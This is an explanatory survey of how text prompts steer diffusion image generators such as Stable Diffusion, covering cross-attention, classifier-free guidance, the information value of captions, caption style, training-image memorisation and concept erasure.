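# Prompt reliance in text-to-image generators and the difficulty of removing concepts

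## How does a text prompt steer an image generator?

A text-to-image generator is a model that makes an image from a written description. Its developers train it on a very large collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. A user types a prompt, such as "a bear in the style of Van Gogh", and the model makes a new picture to match. Researchers have most closely studied the Stable Diffusion family of generators, which first appeared in August 2022. Anyone can download their weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does), so outsiders can inspect and alter these models.

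The prompt is only one of the things that shape the picture. Random numbers set the starting point, the half-finished image constrains what can follow, and the model has learned what pictures generally look like. Prompt reliance is the extent to which the output depends on the text rather than on these other influences. It matters when someone wants to remove a concept from a trained generator, such as a living artist's style, because most removal methods use the artist's name to locate the style.

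### Training and sampling

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it learns to make pictures by learning to clean up spoiled ones. The standard recipe comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020). Take a training image $x_0$ and a grid of random numbers $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix them:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

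As the step number $t$ goes from 1 to 1,000, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.28 in the mixture at step 500, and the noise has a weight of about 0.96. By step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, and the result looks like pure static.

The network receives the mixture and the step number, and its output is an estimate of $\epsilon$. This estimate is the noise prediction. Each round of training picks an image, a step and some noise at random, compares the prediction with the noise that actually went in, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the squared difference. In a text-to-image generator the network also receives the caption $y$, after a text encoder $\tau$ has turned it into vectors (lists of numbers), so the quantity to shrink is

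$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ stands for the network. Nothing in this formula checks whether a picture matches its caption. The caption is an extra clue to what lies under the noise, and training rewards its use only as far as it improves the prediction.

Generation runs the other way, starting from a grid of pure noise determined by a number called the seed. The network predicts the noise in the grid, the sampling program removes some of it, and the slightly cleaner grid goes back into the network. The 2020 recipe repeats this 1,000 times, adding a little fresh noise at every step except the last. Later samplers need far fewer steps. *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, gives 50 as usually enough and shows clear damage at 15. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention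 Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) notes that two seeds produce drastically different pictures even for the same prompt.

One complication is that Stable Diffusion does none of this on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained a separate network to compress images and to restore them, then ran the whole diffusion process on the compressed version, which is much cheaper. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 colour values, shrinks to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, 16,384 in all. The restoring half of the compression network turns the finished grid into a picture at the very end. ("Image" below means this grid wherever the text describes a step of generation.)

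### From words to vectors

The first Stable Diffusion models use the text encoder from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Before encoding, a tokenizer converts the prompt to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one is split into several. The tokenizer also adds a marker at each end of the sequence. The encoder then converts the sequence into one vector per token. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each vector has 768 numbers.

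CLIP's training determines what those numbers encode. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs and pushed each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from those of all the other texts in the batch. CLIP learned to match images with text and does not generate images, so its text vectors capture whatever helps to tell one captioned picture from another.

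Stable Diffusion used this encoder, which the *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* describes as fixed and pretrained. The image network therefore had to learn from captioned pictures what to draw for the vectors the encoder already produced. The original latent diffusion model of Rombach and colleagues had instead trained its own text encoder together with the image network.

The encoder also processes text from left to right, so each token's vector can draw on the tokens before it but not those after it. In "a bear in the style of Van Gogh", the vector for "bear" therefore contains nothing about the painter, while the vector for "Gogh" can contain information about the bear. The end marker's vector can draw on the whole phrase.

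### Cross-attention

The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net, a design that processes the image at several levels of coarseness and then works back up to full detail. At most of these levels sit cross-attention layers, in which each region of the image draws information from the words of the prompt. In the first Stable Diffusion models the text has no other way in. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

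$Q$, $K$ and $V$ (query, key and value) are tables of vectors. $Q$ has one row for each region of the image, computed from what that region contains so far. $K$ and $V$ have one row for each token, computed from the token's vector by two different learned matrices. A token's key determines which regions it affects, and its value is the information it passes to them.

Multiplying $Q$ by $K^T$ gives a score for every pairing of a region with a token, which is high when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The softmax then turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a region near the middle of the picture has scores of 3 for "bear", 1 for "style" and 0 for "Gogh", ignoring the other tokens. The weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and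 0.04, and the layer updates the region using a blend of the three tokens' values in those proportions. The queries change from step to step because the image does, but the keys and values depend only on the prompt and stay the same.

Hertz and colleagues looked at these weights in Imagen, a generator from Google, and found that the pixels of a bear gave most weight to the word "bear". Turning up the weights for "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball" made the ball fluffier, and turning them down made it less fluffy. This is better evidence than the maps alone that the weights affect the image and don't merely correlate with it. The maps also showed that the layout of the picture was already in place in the early steps.

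Other layers also carry visual knowledge. In self-attention layers, regions of the image exchange information and the text plays no direct part. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention helped form the car in both pictures. One pair of pictures is a weak basis for a general rule, but it shows that a generator can draw something its prompt does not name.

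### The empty prompt and classifier-free guidance

A generator that follows only its prompted noise predictions often matches the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* by Ho and Salimans (2022), which also uses a prediction made without a description. Blanking out the captions of a random share of training examples teaches the same network to make both predictions. In Stable Diffusion, the blank caption is an empty prompt that still passes through the text encoder, so the network receives CLIP's encoding of an empty string (*DiG-IN*, 2023).

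The share of captions blanked during training can be small. Ho and Salimans used category labels such as "malamute" instead of captions, and tried blanking 10, 20 and 50 per cent of them. Blanking 10 or 20 per cent worked about equally well, while 50 per cent was consistently worse. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) blanked 20 per cent of captions in an extra round of training for an early OpenAI text-to-image model. CompVis, the Munich research group that hosts the first Stable Diffusion weights, lists 10 per cent for versions 1.3 and 1.4.

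At each step of generation the network now runs twice, once with the prompt and once with the empty prompt, and the sampling program combines the two results:

$$e = e_{\text{empty}} + s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and $s$, the guidance scale, multiplies it. Take a single one of the 16,384 numbers in a noise prediction. Say it is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. The prompt has shifted it by 0.3. At a scale of 7.5, the default that Hugging Face gives for Stable Diffusion, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With $s = 1$ it would have been 0.5, the plain prompted prediction, and with $s = 0$ the prompt would have dropped out altogether. The value in use lies far outside the range between the network's two actual predictions. (The 2022 paper writes the same thing as $(1+w)\,e_{\text{prompt}} - w\,e_{\text{empty}}$,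 so its $w$ is $s - 1$, here 6.5.)

If both predictions were exact, their difference would point in the direction that makes the caption a more likely description of the image. Guidance would then favour images roughly in proportion to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{s}$, where $p(x)$ is how common the image $x$ is in general and $p(c \mid x)$ is how probable the caption $c$ is given that image. If two images were equally common but the caption was twice as probable for one of them, that image would get twice the weight at $s = 1$ and about 181 times the weight at $s = 7.5$. Ho and Salimans add that a real network's predictions are approximations and need not correspond to any classifier that gives $p(c \mid x)$, so the formula explains the intention behind guidance better than it predicts the output.

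Stronger guidance makes the images less varied. In their tests on small pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they measured FID, the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, where lower is better. FID was lowest, at 1.55, when $s = 1.1$, and it was 26.22 at $s = 5$. Over the same range the Inception score, which is high when a classifier can label the images with confidence, rose from 66 to 260. The pictures became more typical of their labels and more like one another, and strong guidance also oversaturated their colours. Some guidance clearly helps with free text. Rombach and colleagues cut the FID of their text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63 with a scale of only 1.5.

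Training determines how much the network's own prediction changes with the prompt, while whoever runs the model can set the multiplier to any value. A picture made with a multiplier of 7.5 reflects both effects, so they need to be separated when assessing prompt reliance.

### Which generators the evidence comes from

Most experiments on prompt reliance and on removing concepts use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Both started from the weights of version 1.2 and continued training on captioned pictures that scored well for looks, with 10 per cent of captions blanked. Version 1.4 trained for 225,000 further steps, according to CompVis, and version 1.5 for 595,000, according to the model card *stable diffusion v1 5*. Version 2.0, from November 2022, has a different text encoder and started training from scratch.

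These models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and newer generators use other designs. Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the U-Net with a transformer that mixes text and image vectors in both directions, so the text vectors now change along with the image instead of staying fixed. Autoregressive generators build a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. *Obliviate* (2026) covers three of them, Liquid, Janus-Pro and Emu3-Gen. Some techniques have carried over. The textbook-style survey *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same blanking and guidance for flow-matching models, which predict a direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. A finding about cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not hold for a newer generator unless it is tested there.

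### Erasing Van Gogh

Concept erasure means changing a trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, called the target concept. The target may be an object, a person, a style or a kind of content such as nudity. Gandikota and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 1,000 small updates to the weights, using only the concept's name and no pictures. When they changed only the cross-attention layers to erase Van Gogh's style, prompts with his name stopped producing it, and the styles of other artists barely changed.

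Van Gogh's style is still a common test case. *ActErase* (2026) removes it, along with the styles of Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso, then generates images from 50 prompts per artist and scores them with a style classifier. *Obliviate* uses 500 prompts for Van Gogh, and the examples it shows all name him. A low score on prompts like these shows that the name no longer produces the style, but not whether the model has lost the ability to paint in that style or can still do so when prompted without the words "Van Gogh".

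## Why does training on captions make a generator depend on them?

A generator learns to depend on captions because they help it predict noise, and training rewards only better noise prediction. Some prompt reliance is therefore a sign that training has worked. Whether a generator relies on prompts too much depends on what it uses the text for, and people use the term "prompt reliance" for at least three different things.

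### Three senses of prompt reliance

A caption can give the model information that it needs and can't get from the noisy image. When an image is almost entirely noise, the model can't tell from the pixels whether it shows a bear or a car, but it can tell from the word "bear" in the caption. The model relies on the text too much only if giving the text less weight would make its noise predictions more accurate on captioned pictures from outside the training set.

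The text can also retrieve particular training images. A sign of overfitting is that a caption helps the generator far more with training images than with similar images it has never seen. In *Membership Inference on Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Conditional Likelihood Discrepancy*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that generators overfit images given their captions more than they overfit the images alone, which they call conditional overfitting. They checked this on a Stable Diffusion model that had received extra training on captioned photographs. Close copying of a training image is the extreme case. However, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* that strengthening the influence of a prompt's content words inside cross-attention can improve the match to the prompt while similarity to training images stays about the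 same.

Finally, the text may be the only control that users and editors have. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025), in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, describe prompt engineering (wording and rewording the prompt) as the main way people interact with these models. This dependence comes from people and interfaces more than from the network. Someone at a text box can't reach a style that no wording brings out, and an editor who locates a style by the artist's name sees only what the name brings out. Editors rely too much on the text when they treat the response to a name as a complete account of what the generator can draw. They can catch this mistake by trying a cue other than the name. Anyone who holds the weights has several, including a starting image and the weights themselves.

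Only the reliance on information follows directly from the training objective, and a short calculation shows how large it ought to be.

### What a caption is worth during training

The argument is easier to follow for guesses of the clean image than for guesses of the noise. Call the clean image $x$, its noisy version $x_t$ and the caption $y$. Under squared error the best guess is always an average. Without a caption it is $m_0 = E[x \mid x_t]$, the average over all the images that could lie under the noise. With one it is $m_1 = E[x \mid x_t, y]$, the average over those that also fit the caption. The error without the caption splits into two parts:

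$$x - m_0 = (x - m_1) + (m_1 - m_0)$$

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because $m_1 - m_0$ is fixed for any given $x_t$ and $y$, while $x - m_1$ averages to zero (that is what it means for $m_1$ to be the average). This leaves

$$E\lVert x - m_0\rVert^2 - E\lVert x - m_1\rVert^2 = E\lVert m_1 - m_0\rVert^2$$

The left side is how much the caption reduces the error. The right side is the mean squared distance between the guess with the caption and the guess without it. So a caption changes an ideal network's guess exactly as much as it reduces the network's error. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same result for noise predictions.

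Now suppose that an "image" is a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and that the caption states which. With the caption, the best guess has an error of 0. Without it, under heavy noise, the best guess is 0 and the squared error is 1. Under light noise, the number is clear from the noisy image, so the caption adds almost nothing. Between these extremes, the best guess without a caption is $\tanh(a x_t / b^2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights of the image and the noise in the mixture. Averaging its squared error gives the figures below, whose first two rows correspond to steps 1,000 and 500 of Ho and colleagues' schedule.

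| Weight of image | Weight of noise | Squared error saved in guessing the image | Squared error saved in predicting the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00004 |
| 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

The network is trained to predict the noise, so the last column is the one that matters in training. It equals the third column multiplied by $a^2/b^2$. When the mixture is almost pure static, the network can predict the noise nearly perfectly by returning its input, and knowing the image hardly improves the prediction. Training therefore rewards the use of captions most at intermediate noise levels. Kong and colleagues found the same pattern in practice, with very heavy and very light noise contributing almost nothing. The noise levels at which the prompt most affects a finished picture may be different.

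Captions reduce the network's error in removing noise by a different amount at each noise level. Half the total reduction over all noise levels, measured on a logarithmic scale of signal to noise, is the mutual information between captions and images, a standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the toy case it is exactly one bit, enough to identify one of two equally common images. If captions had nothing to do with their images, the mutual information would be zero and the ideal network would ignore the captions.

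Web captions fall somewhere in between. Suppose one caption in ten names the wrong number. Under heavy noise, the best guess for a picture captioned "+1" is now 0.8, and the caption reduces the error by 0.64 instead of 1. A network that treated every caption as correct would still guess 1, and its average error would be 0.4, compared with 0.36 for the ideal network. The caption shifts this network's guess by 1, so the squared shift is also 1, but the error falls by only 0.6. A network can therefore be said to over-rely on captions when, on fresh captioned images, the squared shift that the text causes is larger than the reduction in error. If the squared shift is smaller, the network makes too little use of its captions.

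In the same example, even a generator with no excess could disappoint its users. The ideal generator draws −1 one time in ten when asked for "+1", because one in ten of the pictures with that caption really was −1. Classifier-free guidance fixes this by exaggerating the odds. At a scale of 7.5, its idealised formula turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 14 million to 1. Sloppy captions are probably only one reason why real generators need guidance. According to *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Google's Imagen "depends critically" on it to follow text effectively.

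A strong response to text is weak evidence that a generator is retrieving a picture it saw in training. In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) kept the noisy image fixed, replaced its caption with other texts, and checked whether a small step towards the new prediction raised or lowered the error. Such steps had less room to lower the error for training images than for other images. How far the prediction moved when the text changed did little, on its own, to separate the two groups.

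Kong and colleagues applied their measure to Stable Diffusion 2.1 by regenerating real photographs with one word missing from each caption and comparing the results with the originals. Leaving out "bed" from the caption of a woman in a hospital changed nothing, since the rest of the caption already implied a bed, and "airplane" added nothing to a caption that contained "turboprop". The information that a word adds to the rest of its caption predicted the size of the change in the picture much better than cross-attention weights did. A word can have a high attention weight in a region even if removing it would leave the picture unchanged.

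Words with little information reliably had little effect, but a word with a lot of information sometimes changed the whole picture rather than just the part it described. The formulas behind all such measurements assume ideal predictions, so with a real network the estimate may be too high or too low, with no guarantee of knowing which. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) nonetheless uses the measure in concept erasure, to quantify what a concept's name contributes to an image.

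### Why pictures made with a description look better

A network uses its captions because they lower its error. That doesn't quite explain why having a caption or label also improves the pictures themselves, even in tests that never check them against the description. In *Why Are Conditional Generative Models Better Than Unconditional Ones?*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2022) offer the explanation that pictures with the same label are more alike than pictures in general, so each group is easier to imitate than the whole collection.

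Their proposition makes this precise. Let $q(x)$ be the distribution of real images, $q(x \mid c)$ the distribution of those with condition $c$, and $D$ a measure of how badly a model fits a distribution. The model $p_{\theta,E}$ has main weights $\theta$ and an input vector $E$, which can stand for a condition. Suppose that for every $\theta$ and every $c$

$$\min_E D\big(q(x \mid c)\,\Vert\, p_{\theta,E}\big) < \min_E D\big(q(x)\,\Vert\, p_{\theta,E}\big)$$

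Suppose that adjusting the input vector alone always fits a single group better than it fits the whole collection. Then, under mild technical assumptions, the best model trained with conditions matches the full collection of images more closely than the best model trained without them. If the misfit measure $D$ is convex, this follows because the misfit of a blend of groups is at most the groups' average misfit, and each group's misfit is assumed to be smaller than that of the undivided collection.

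The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which has to hold for every setting of the weights and for every group. Bao and colleagues concede that it is generally hard to verify in practice. They also assume unlimited data. They can check the assumption in a case like the toy example, where the data form several separate clumps and the model can produce only one bell curve at a time. A single curve fitted to clumps around −1 and +1 has to spread over both, so it puts much of its output near 0, where there are no images. With a label for each clump, the model can fit them one by one.

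The experiments are more persuasive than the proposition. Bao and colleagues trained diffusion models of the same design on four collections of small images. One version was unconditioned, a second was conditioned on the collection's category labels, and a third on cluster numbers that an algorithm assigned by grouping images with similar features, without human labels. The figures are FID scores, where lower is better.

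| Images | No condition | Category labels | Automatic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (everyday objects and animals, ten classes) | 2.72 | 2.24 | 2.23 |
| CelebA (celebrities' faces) | 2.14 | not tested | 1.91 |
| LSUN Bedroom (bedrooms) | 2.69 | not tested | 2.25 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 6.44 | 3.08 | 3.94 |

The last column shows the best result where several numbers of clusters were tried, so it slightly overstates how well clustering works, but on CIFAR10 even the worst choice (2.34) beat having no condition. The clusters need to be meaningful. When the algorithm grouped images by raw pixel values, it put unrelated objects in the same cluster and the results were much worse.

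None of these conditions is a sentence, so extending the result to captions is an inference, though a reasonable one. It suggests that the network benefits from any information that narrows down the picture, whether or not it is in words. In a text-to-image generator, that information comes from the caption.

Researchers score a conditional model using conditions taken from real data, which gives it an advantage over an unconditional model because it doesn't have to decide what to draw. Harvey and Wood (2023), in *Visual Chain-of-Thought Diffusion Models*, removed this advantage by training a small second network to generate a condition, in the form of a CLIP image vector, and having the main network draw a picture to fit it. With no outside information, FID fell from 3.53 to 1.83 on animal faces and from 6.39 to 4.73 on human faces. A good part of the weakness of unprompted generation thus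 seems to come from having to decide what to draw and draw it in one process.

Very detailed conditions improved the results only with longer training. With a small training budget, they made the results worse. Harvey and Wood guess that this happens because the network is trained on too few examples close to any one detailed condition.

### What becomes of the prediction without a prompt

A text-to-image generator is trained to draw without a description only on the small share of examples with blank captions. This task is also harder than drawing from a description, for the reasons Bao and colleagues give. The lack of training becomes visible after fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a narrower task.

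*Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports Inception scores, where higher is better, for 5,000 pictures generated without any condition by each of six models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 14.1. Three models that descend from the Stable Diffusion 1 series scored lower. Zero-1-to-3, which draws an object from a new angle, scored 9.1. InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures on written instructions, scored 5.9. Versatile Diffusion, which had been through three rounds of fine-tuning and was used here to make variations on a picture, scored 2.7.

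Errors in the empty-prompt prediction also damage prompted pictures, because guidance amplifies the difference between the prompted and empty-prompt predictions at every step. At a scale of 7.5, the empty-prompt prediction has a weight of −6.5, so an error of 0.1 in it shifts the result by 0.65 in the opposite direction, even if the prompted prediction is perfect.

The remedy they tested leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and uses another model's empty prediction at each step. Using the prediction from Stable Diffusion 1.4 improved Versatile Diffusion's FID from 8.38 to 6.68, and using the one from PixArt-α, which has a different architecture, improved it to 6.29. Yet PixArt-α's own unprompted pictures had an Inception score of only 9.2, barely above Zero-1-to-3's, so that score is evidently a poor guide to which model's empty prediction will help.

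Borrowing from the original model did not always help. With an image generator that takes category labels, it helped after fine-tuning on two large collections, one of scenes and one of food, but not on Caltech101, which is less than a tenth the size. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues think the model trained on Caltech101 long enough to learn both tasks. They also report less damage from methods such as ControlNet, which fine-tune by adding an adapter to the model.

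This evidence about prompt reliance is mixed. Fine-tuning a model with conditions can leave it drawing badly without them, but most of the conditions in these tests were pictures or camera angles, and text was secondary or absent. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on captions in the ordinary way, produced plausible pictures from an empty prompt, so caption training alone did not remove its ability to draw unprompted.

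### How the style of the captions changes the result

If a generator depends on the information in its captions, changing the captions should change the generator even when the pictures stay the same. Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*. They continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on a million attractive pictures from the web, in the same order every time, and varied only the captions. One version used the text that came with the pictures, which was short, noisy and sometimes unrelated to them. Others used synthetic captions written by a vision-language model (an AI system that can describe pictures). Developers had already started using synthetic captions by then. Stable Diffusion 3 used them for part of its training, and some generators use nothing else.

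Brack and colleagues tested the results on over 1,000 short prompts and three longer versions of each, generating ten pictures per prompt. They automatically scored each picture for attractiveness and for how well it matched its prompt. Long, accurate captions from the strongest describer gave the best match to prompts of every length, as expected from the toy case with the unreliable caption. But the messy web captions gave the most attractive pictures overall. Brack and colleagues suggest that a small network has to divide its capacity, and that when captions describe little of the content, it gains more from learning how good pictures look in general.

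Dense captions also caused problems with short prompts. For "fog rolling into New York City", the model trained on dense captions produced pictures that resembled one another, and it generally tended towards plain grey backgrounds. Its training captions had described nearly everything in the picture, so a prompt that left most details open was unlike any of them.

Mixing caption lengths at random largely solved the problem. It gave the best scores for matching the prompt, closed much of the gap in how good the images looked, and reduced the loss of variety. But mixing captions written in the voices of twenty invented characters, such as a photographer or a biologist, made the model much worse at following prompts.

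The captions also affected how often the model drew men. For 150 occupations, the share of men in the generated pictures moved close to the share in the training pictures when the captions were synthetic. It moved less with the original web captions, which mention men less often. The training pictures were identical in each case, so this is fairly direct evidence that the wording of captions affects what a generator draws when the prompt leaves a detail open. The study covers only one small, old design and a short period of extra training. Brack and colleagues argue that the lessons carry over to other models but did not test this.

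In a study accepted at ICLR 2026, Zhang and colleagues varied the length and specificity of prompts for several generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Large. More detailed prompts led to less varied pictures. The variety stopped falling when prompts became much longer, at around 30 words for most models, probably because the pictures no longer reflected everything in the prompt. Pictures also matched their prompts less closely as the prompts grew.

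Less variety under a longer prompt is not in itself a sign of over-reliance, since fewer pictures fit a longer description. A fairer test compares the generator with real photographs that have the same captions. On one large web collection, the generators' shortfall in variety was slightly larger for short prompts than for long ones. (On ImageNet the pattern was different, which may reflect how the researchers matched photographs to prompts.)

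Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty with short prompts to a gap in training. The prompt "a dog" doesn't specify the breed, setting or light, so to draw a natural range of dogs, a generator would need to have learned how often each combination occurs. Training on detailed captions teaches it what to draw once those details are given, but not how often they occur together. When Zhang's team had a language model add the missing details before generation, the pictures became more attractive and more varied, in some cases more varied than the real photographs, but they matched the original prompt less well.

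## Does dependence on captions lead to copying of training images?

Dependence on captions can lead to copying, although generators also copy without captions and never reproduce most captioned training images. Memorisation, the close reproduction of a particular training image, is the most direct evidence that text can retrieve a stored picture. A caption that belongs to a single training image may point only to that image.

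Most studies measure copying with SSCD, a copy-detection network that gives a pair of images a similarity score close to 1 when they are nearly identical. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) treated scores above 0.5 as likely copies of at least part of an image. They ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and searched about 400 million training images, roughly 40 per cent of the total, for matches. About 1.2 per cent of the generated images scored above 0.5. The search probably missed some copies and wrongly flagged some images with simple textures. The prompt did not always describe the generated image. For example, a prompt for a flower made of fire produced a close match to a training image whose caption was about orchids and named a different artist.

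### Captions as keys

The usual explanation for copying had been duplication, since images that appear often on the web also appear often in the training data. Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 groups, each with at least 250 near-identical images, among 8 million images from LAION, the web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 1.4 closely reproduced some of these images, but only from groups whose captions were also similar.

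To isolate the effect of captions, they continued training Stable Diffusion 2.1 on photographs from ten ImageNet categories. The pictures stayed the same and the captions came in four kinds:

- a fixed caption, "An image", for every picture
- a class caption, "An image of" followed by the category
- a description of each picture, written by the captioning model BLIP
- a random string of six tokens for each picture

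They then generated 4,000 pictures from each model and recorded the similarity score that only the top 5 per cent exceeded, because an average over all the pictures would hide a small number of copies. All four models copied more than the original did before the extra training. The model with the fixed caption copied least and the one with descriptions copied most. Random strings led to less copying than descriptions even though almost every picture had its own string, so a caption evidently works better as a cue when it relates to the picture. Somepalli and colleagues compare very specific captions to "keys into the memory of the diffusion model".

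In those runs the text encoder stayed fixed. Training it along with the image network increased copying with every kind of caption, most clearly with descriptions and random strings. This is plausibly because a fixed encoder has to represent nonsense with vectors it learned for sensible text, while an encoder in training can give each string a more distinctive vector.

If a model reproduces training images by linking them to their captions, giving an image several captions should weaken each link. Somepalli and colleagues tested this on 10,000 LAION images, repeating some of them more often in training. More repetition increased copying when the caption was repeated with the image, but reduced it when each repeat could have any of 20 captions generated by BLIP. When images appeared five times as often as normal, the similarity score was 0.663 with repeated captions and 0.470 with varied ones.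 Without duplicates, varied captions cut the score from 0.638 to 0.420. Presumably, when an image has many captions, training reinforces its link to each one less often. Varied captions made FID moderately worse at high levels of duplication.

Along with captions, image complexity influenced copying. Without duplication in the training data, the copied images tended to be visually simple, with a correlation of about −0.3 between an image's complexity and its similarity score.

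### One label for each image

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, took language out of the question by training small generators from scratch with numbered labels. Their starting point was that a perfectly trained diffusion model would do nothing but copy. On a finite training set, the best guess of the clean image without a caption is a weighted average of the training images $x_n$:

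$$m_0 = \sum_n w_n x_n, \qquad w_n \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - a\,x_n\rVert^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

The exact solution to the training objective gives the most weight to the training images closest to the noisy input $x_t$. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight falls on one image, and generation ends on that image. Real generators produce new pictures because they only approximate this solution.

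With a label, the sum includes only the images that carry it. If every image has its own label, the sum has one term, so the best guess is the image with that label, regardless of the noisy input. The network then needs to learn only one fixed answer per label, which is presumably easier than learning to sort thousands of images by distance.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny photographs. Gu and colleagues counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Without labels, the generator produced no copies, even after 12,000 passes through the collection. When each image had a unique label, copies made up more than 65 per cent of the output.

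Random labels led to about as much copying as the ten true categories. On a smaller set of 5,000 images, giving every image the same label produced about 10 per cent copies, while assigning 1,000 labels at random produced more than 90 per cent. A random label can't improve the noise prediction for a new image, so any influence it has on the output counts as excess reliance on the condition.

The network in Gu and colleagues' experiments learned its own vector for each label, with no fixed encoder in between. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with Somepalli and colleagues' test, in which random strings did not cause the most copying. When Somepalli and colleagues trained the encoder too, copying with random strings jumped, which fits this explanation.

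Image generators can copy training images even when trained without labels. When Gu and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 unlabelled images, more than 90 per cent of its output was copied. Labels and captions make copying possible with far larger training sets, and they determine which image the model copies.

Gu and colleagues also found this effect in a text-to-image generator, Stable Diffusion, after fine-tuning its image network on 1,000 photographs from ten categories. When every caption was "a picture", 2.85 per cent of the generated images were copies of training photographs. Adding the category name to the captions raised this to 10.67 per cent, even though about a hundred photographs shared each name. With 2,000 photographs, both figures were below 0.25 per cent. When they fine-tuned only a small add-on to the network, the lightest setting produced no copies.

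Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, looked for an earlier sign of the same problem. They trained generators on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of classes, which an algorithm formed by grouping similar pictures, and compared the error on training images with the error on unseen ones:

$$G = \frac{L_{\text{unseen}} - L_{\text{train}}}{L_{\text{train}}}$$

If the error is 1.0 on training images and 1.2 on unseen images, the gap $G$ is 0.2. Finer classes widened the gap, mainly at higher noise levels, but made no difference at the lowest ones. High noise corresponds to the early steps of generation, when the layout forms, so a specific condition seems to have its effect before the details appear.

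A network can fit its training images better than other images without ever reproducing one, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean copying. Kaiser and Kollmann describe text as the extreme case of a fine-grained condition, but they tested only classes. The closest evidence for text is the conditional overfitting that Zhai and colleagues reported in 2024.

### Treating the images and treating the text

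If copying came mainly from the images, making them harder to memorise should reduce copying with or without captions. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*. They add noise to each training image once and save the result. At noise levels above that of the saved copies, where the network learns layout, it trains only on those copies, and their random noise is hard to memorise. It sees the clean images only at lower noise levels, where it learns fine detail.

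For generators without captions, the method worked well on small collections. With 1,000 photographs of faces, it cut the share of near-exact copies from 33.9 to 7.5 per cent and slightly improved FID. It barely helped when Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 10,000 captioned pictures. They combined it with two methods that address the text. One, from Somepalli and colleagues, adds noise to the text vectors during training. The other, from *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), skips training examples whose captions change the noise prediction by an unusually large amount.

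| Treatment | Average similarity to nearest training image | Match to the prompt (CLIP score) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.378 | 0.306 | 18.18 |
| Noisy images only | 0.373 | 0.305 | 18.34 |
| Noisy text vectors only | 0.319 | 0.302 | 20.55 |
| Noisy text vectors and noisy images | 0.308 | 0.306 | 21.30 |
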